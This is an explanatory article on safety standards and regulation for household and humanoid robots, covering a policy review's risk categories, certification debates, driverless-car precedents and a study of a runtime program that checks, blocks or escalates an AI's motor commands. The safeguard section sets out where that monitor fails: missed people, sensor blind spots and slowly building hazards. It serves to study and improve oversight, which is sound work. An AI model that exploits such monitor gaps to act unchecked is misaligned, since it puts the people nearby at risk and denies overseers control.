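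Aaron Prather, who works at the standards organisation ASTM, argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards suit static, isolated machines and overlook dynamic stability and contact with untrained people. An engineer can fence off the area that a bolted-down robot arm can reach, but a humanoid can walk out of any such area, and it may fall if someone cuts the power.

ISO has drafted a standard for industrial robots that balance themselves. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that helps write the standard, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule. The standard should therefore be ready around July 2028, but it will cover only industrial settings. It also won't settle whether a learned model makes sensible decisions, since a robot can keep its balance while putting knives in the wrong drawer.

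### What the Perlo review found

In a review presented at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Perlo and colleagues compared US, EU and UK policy on conventional robots, self-driving cars and software agents. They sorted the risks of embodied AI into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Accidents; attackers tricking a robot into hurting someone | Among the strongest, mainly for cars, drones and conventional robots |
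| Informational | Recording people without consent; giving false information | Data-protection law and the AI Act cover part of this |
| Economic | Job losses; wealth and power in fewer hands | Underdeveloped |
| Social | Unclear blame for accidents; discrimination; unhealthy attachment to robots | Few rules address these directly |

The review found no good way to certify a robot that can go almost anywhere. A self-driving car mostly stays on roads, but a household robot may enter bedrooms, shops and schools. Perlo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect laboratories that test locks and materials to evaluate such a robot. They also found few reliable safety benchmarks and only vague rules for monitoring robots after sale. For example, it was unclear whether the duty to keep a robot correctable meant adjusting its movements as it worked, sending it a new model or something else.

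The review mainly proposes that governments require robots to pass safety evaluations before the public can use them. Each robot would come with a description of its training, its test results and the places it was designed for, and the law could restrict it to those places. The tests would depend on the risk, so a toy would face easier ones than a driverless limousine. The review also calls for more safety research, clearer liability and plans for workers who lose their jobs. It recommends that industry standards require a "black box" that records what a robot sensed in the minutes before an accident and, if possible, its reasoning. Investigators would be more likely to explain the open drawer with this recording than with the Machinery Regulation's logs, if it also included the memory the robot relied on.

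The EU has since dealt with one of the review's complaints, that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation overlapped in confusing ways. Perlo and colleagues had called the two laws' logging periods contradictory, although a manufacturer that kept its logs for a year would have satisfied both. ISO, which had announced a standard for humanoid robots, is now drafting it. The EU reform changed which law will contain the requirements, but it did not create the tests that the review found missing.

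### A safeguard between the AI and the motors

Engineers can limit what a robot does without waiting for better laws or understanding everything inside its model. They can put a separate program between the AI and the motors that allows or blocks each command the AI sends.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks an AI's requests before a robot carries them out. Suppose an AI asks to pick up an object in a shared room. The program first checks whether the AI has permission to use the gripper there, then compares the request with limits on force, speed and location. It can allow the request, change it, refuse it or ask a person. Here it might allow the grasp at a lower speed. If someone walks up while the arm is moving, the program pauses the arm and can hand control to a supervisor. It also records each request, decision and intervention.

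The researchers tested the design on a simulated arm with a mobile base, using 1,000 trials for each method. In half the trials, the AI tried something it had no permission to do. In the rest, the AI began an allowed action and then something went wrong, such as excessive force or a person coming too close.

| Safeguard | Forbidden actions blocked | Later violations detected | Unsafe actions that continued | Recovery from failures |
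|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Checks built into each skill | 60% | 35% | 65% | 58% |
| Two-stage check before acting | 96% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Separate program that keeps watching | 96% | 61% | 22% | 91% |

A check before acting blocked as many forbidden actions as the full system. But it could not detect a person who walked in afterward, so the program has to keep monitoring during the action.

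The researchers gave the monitor a preset chance of detecting a violation, which averaged 60% across four settings, so the simulation's 61% result is not evidence about real sensors. The monitor detected people coming too close only 25% of the time, largely because it checked for them only in the setting for shared spaces. That setting made up about a quarter of the trials, so the monitor could not have scored much higher. A real robot could likewise miss a visitor who entered a room that its owner had marked as empty.

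The program also blocked every high-risk action that lacked a person's approval. This shows that the approval check works, but because the approvals were random, it doesn't show that a tired supervisor would judge the actions well.

Qin and colleagues report that the checks before each action took less than a millionth of a second. A program like this could therefore intervene in the half-second that is too short for a person to react, if the sensors detect the child in time and the arm can stop.

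That condition is the main weakness of the approach, because the program relies on sensor data. If the camera doesn't detect a wine glass, the program may allow a movement that knocks it over. Looking again with the same camera may not help, but a touch sensor might.

Limits on single actions also don't prevent a danger that builds up slowly. In the storeroom example, the robot was allowed to move the fire extinguisher, the boxes and the paint. An engineer could add a rule against blocking safety equipment, but only after thinking of that danger.

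### Whether certification should come first

Safety researchers want robots certified before they go on sale, mainly because some injuries are permanent and a fault in a shared model can reach thousands of homes before anyone understands it. The Physical AI Safety Institute and others also consider the field neglected, so they don't expect companies to find every serious problem without outside pressure. Perlo and colleagues accept that companies might compete on safety, as Apple has competed on privacy, but think the race to sell robots could easily make them less careful about safety.

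A project at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues, by contrast, that existing rules already obstruct useful machines. In the EU, for example, pilots of non-autonomous drones have to keep them in sight, which rules out flying medicine to a village 20 kilometres away. A US executive order in June 2025 was meant to make longer flights easier. When the EU postponed its AI rules, it conceded that they had proved more burdensome than it expected. Even Perlo and colleagues warn that relying heavily on product liability could discourage companies from making beneficial robots.

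Delaying a robot that would replace a person in a dangerous job can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. This is a good reason not to apply the same tests to every robot, but a much weaker reason to sell a household robot with no outside testing, since the people at risk may include children who never agreed to the risk.

Certification is difficult in practice because nobody yet has good enough tests. Few companies could meet a requirement to prove that a household robot almost never injures anyone, and a certificate based on a short demonstration would give buyers false confidence. Governments could instead let companies start with a few robots in restricted settings and allow more as the safety record grows, which is roughly what they did with driverless cars.

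### How long driverless-car rules took

California passed a law on self-driving cars in 2012 and began issuing test permits in 2014. At first, every test car needed a trained driver, and companies had to report crashes and how often the driver took over. In 2018, the state began to allow tests with nobody in the car if a remote operator could communicate with it. The federal road-safety regulator did not order companies to report crashes involving automated driving until 2021.

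The permits let regulators stop or restrict driverless cars. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks later. In November 2026, the state also barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

Countries also had to decide who is responsible when a car has no driver. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes an authorised company, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while the car drives itself. In Germany, if the car may ask the person in the driver's seat to take over, that person still counts as the driver. If the car needs almost no human input, its keeper is liable for injuries. Perlo and colleagues think the British approach could work for other robots, but object that the German one overlooks the companies that built and updated the car.

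Important parts of the system are still missing after 14 years. For example, companies could refuse to tell Senator Markey's office how often their cars needed remote help, which is one of the most useful measures of whether the cars are becoming more independent.

Driverless cars are an encouraging precedent because the rules and the machines developed together. But regulators had time to learn partly because the cars spread slowly. Waymo still had only about 4,000 in October 2026. If household robots go on sale in 2027 and national accident reporting again takes nine years, that reporting will begin in 2036. This may be soon enough if the robots spread as slowly as robotaxis have, but it would be far too late if companies were making millions of humanoids a year by 2030.

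Cars were also easier to regulate in some ways. They already had number plates, insurers and traffic police, and they drive in public, where other people can see their mistakes. A robot that drops a pan in a private kitchen may leave no record except the manufacturer's. Factories and warehouses are better places to begin, because many employers already have to report serious injuries, and inspectors can visit without entering anyone's home.
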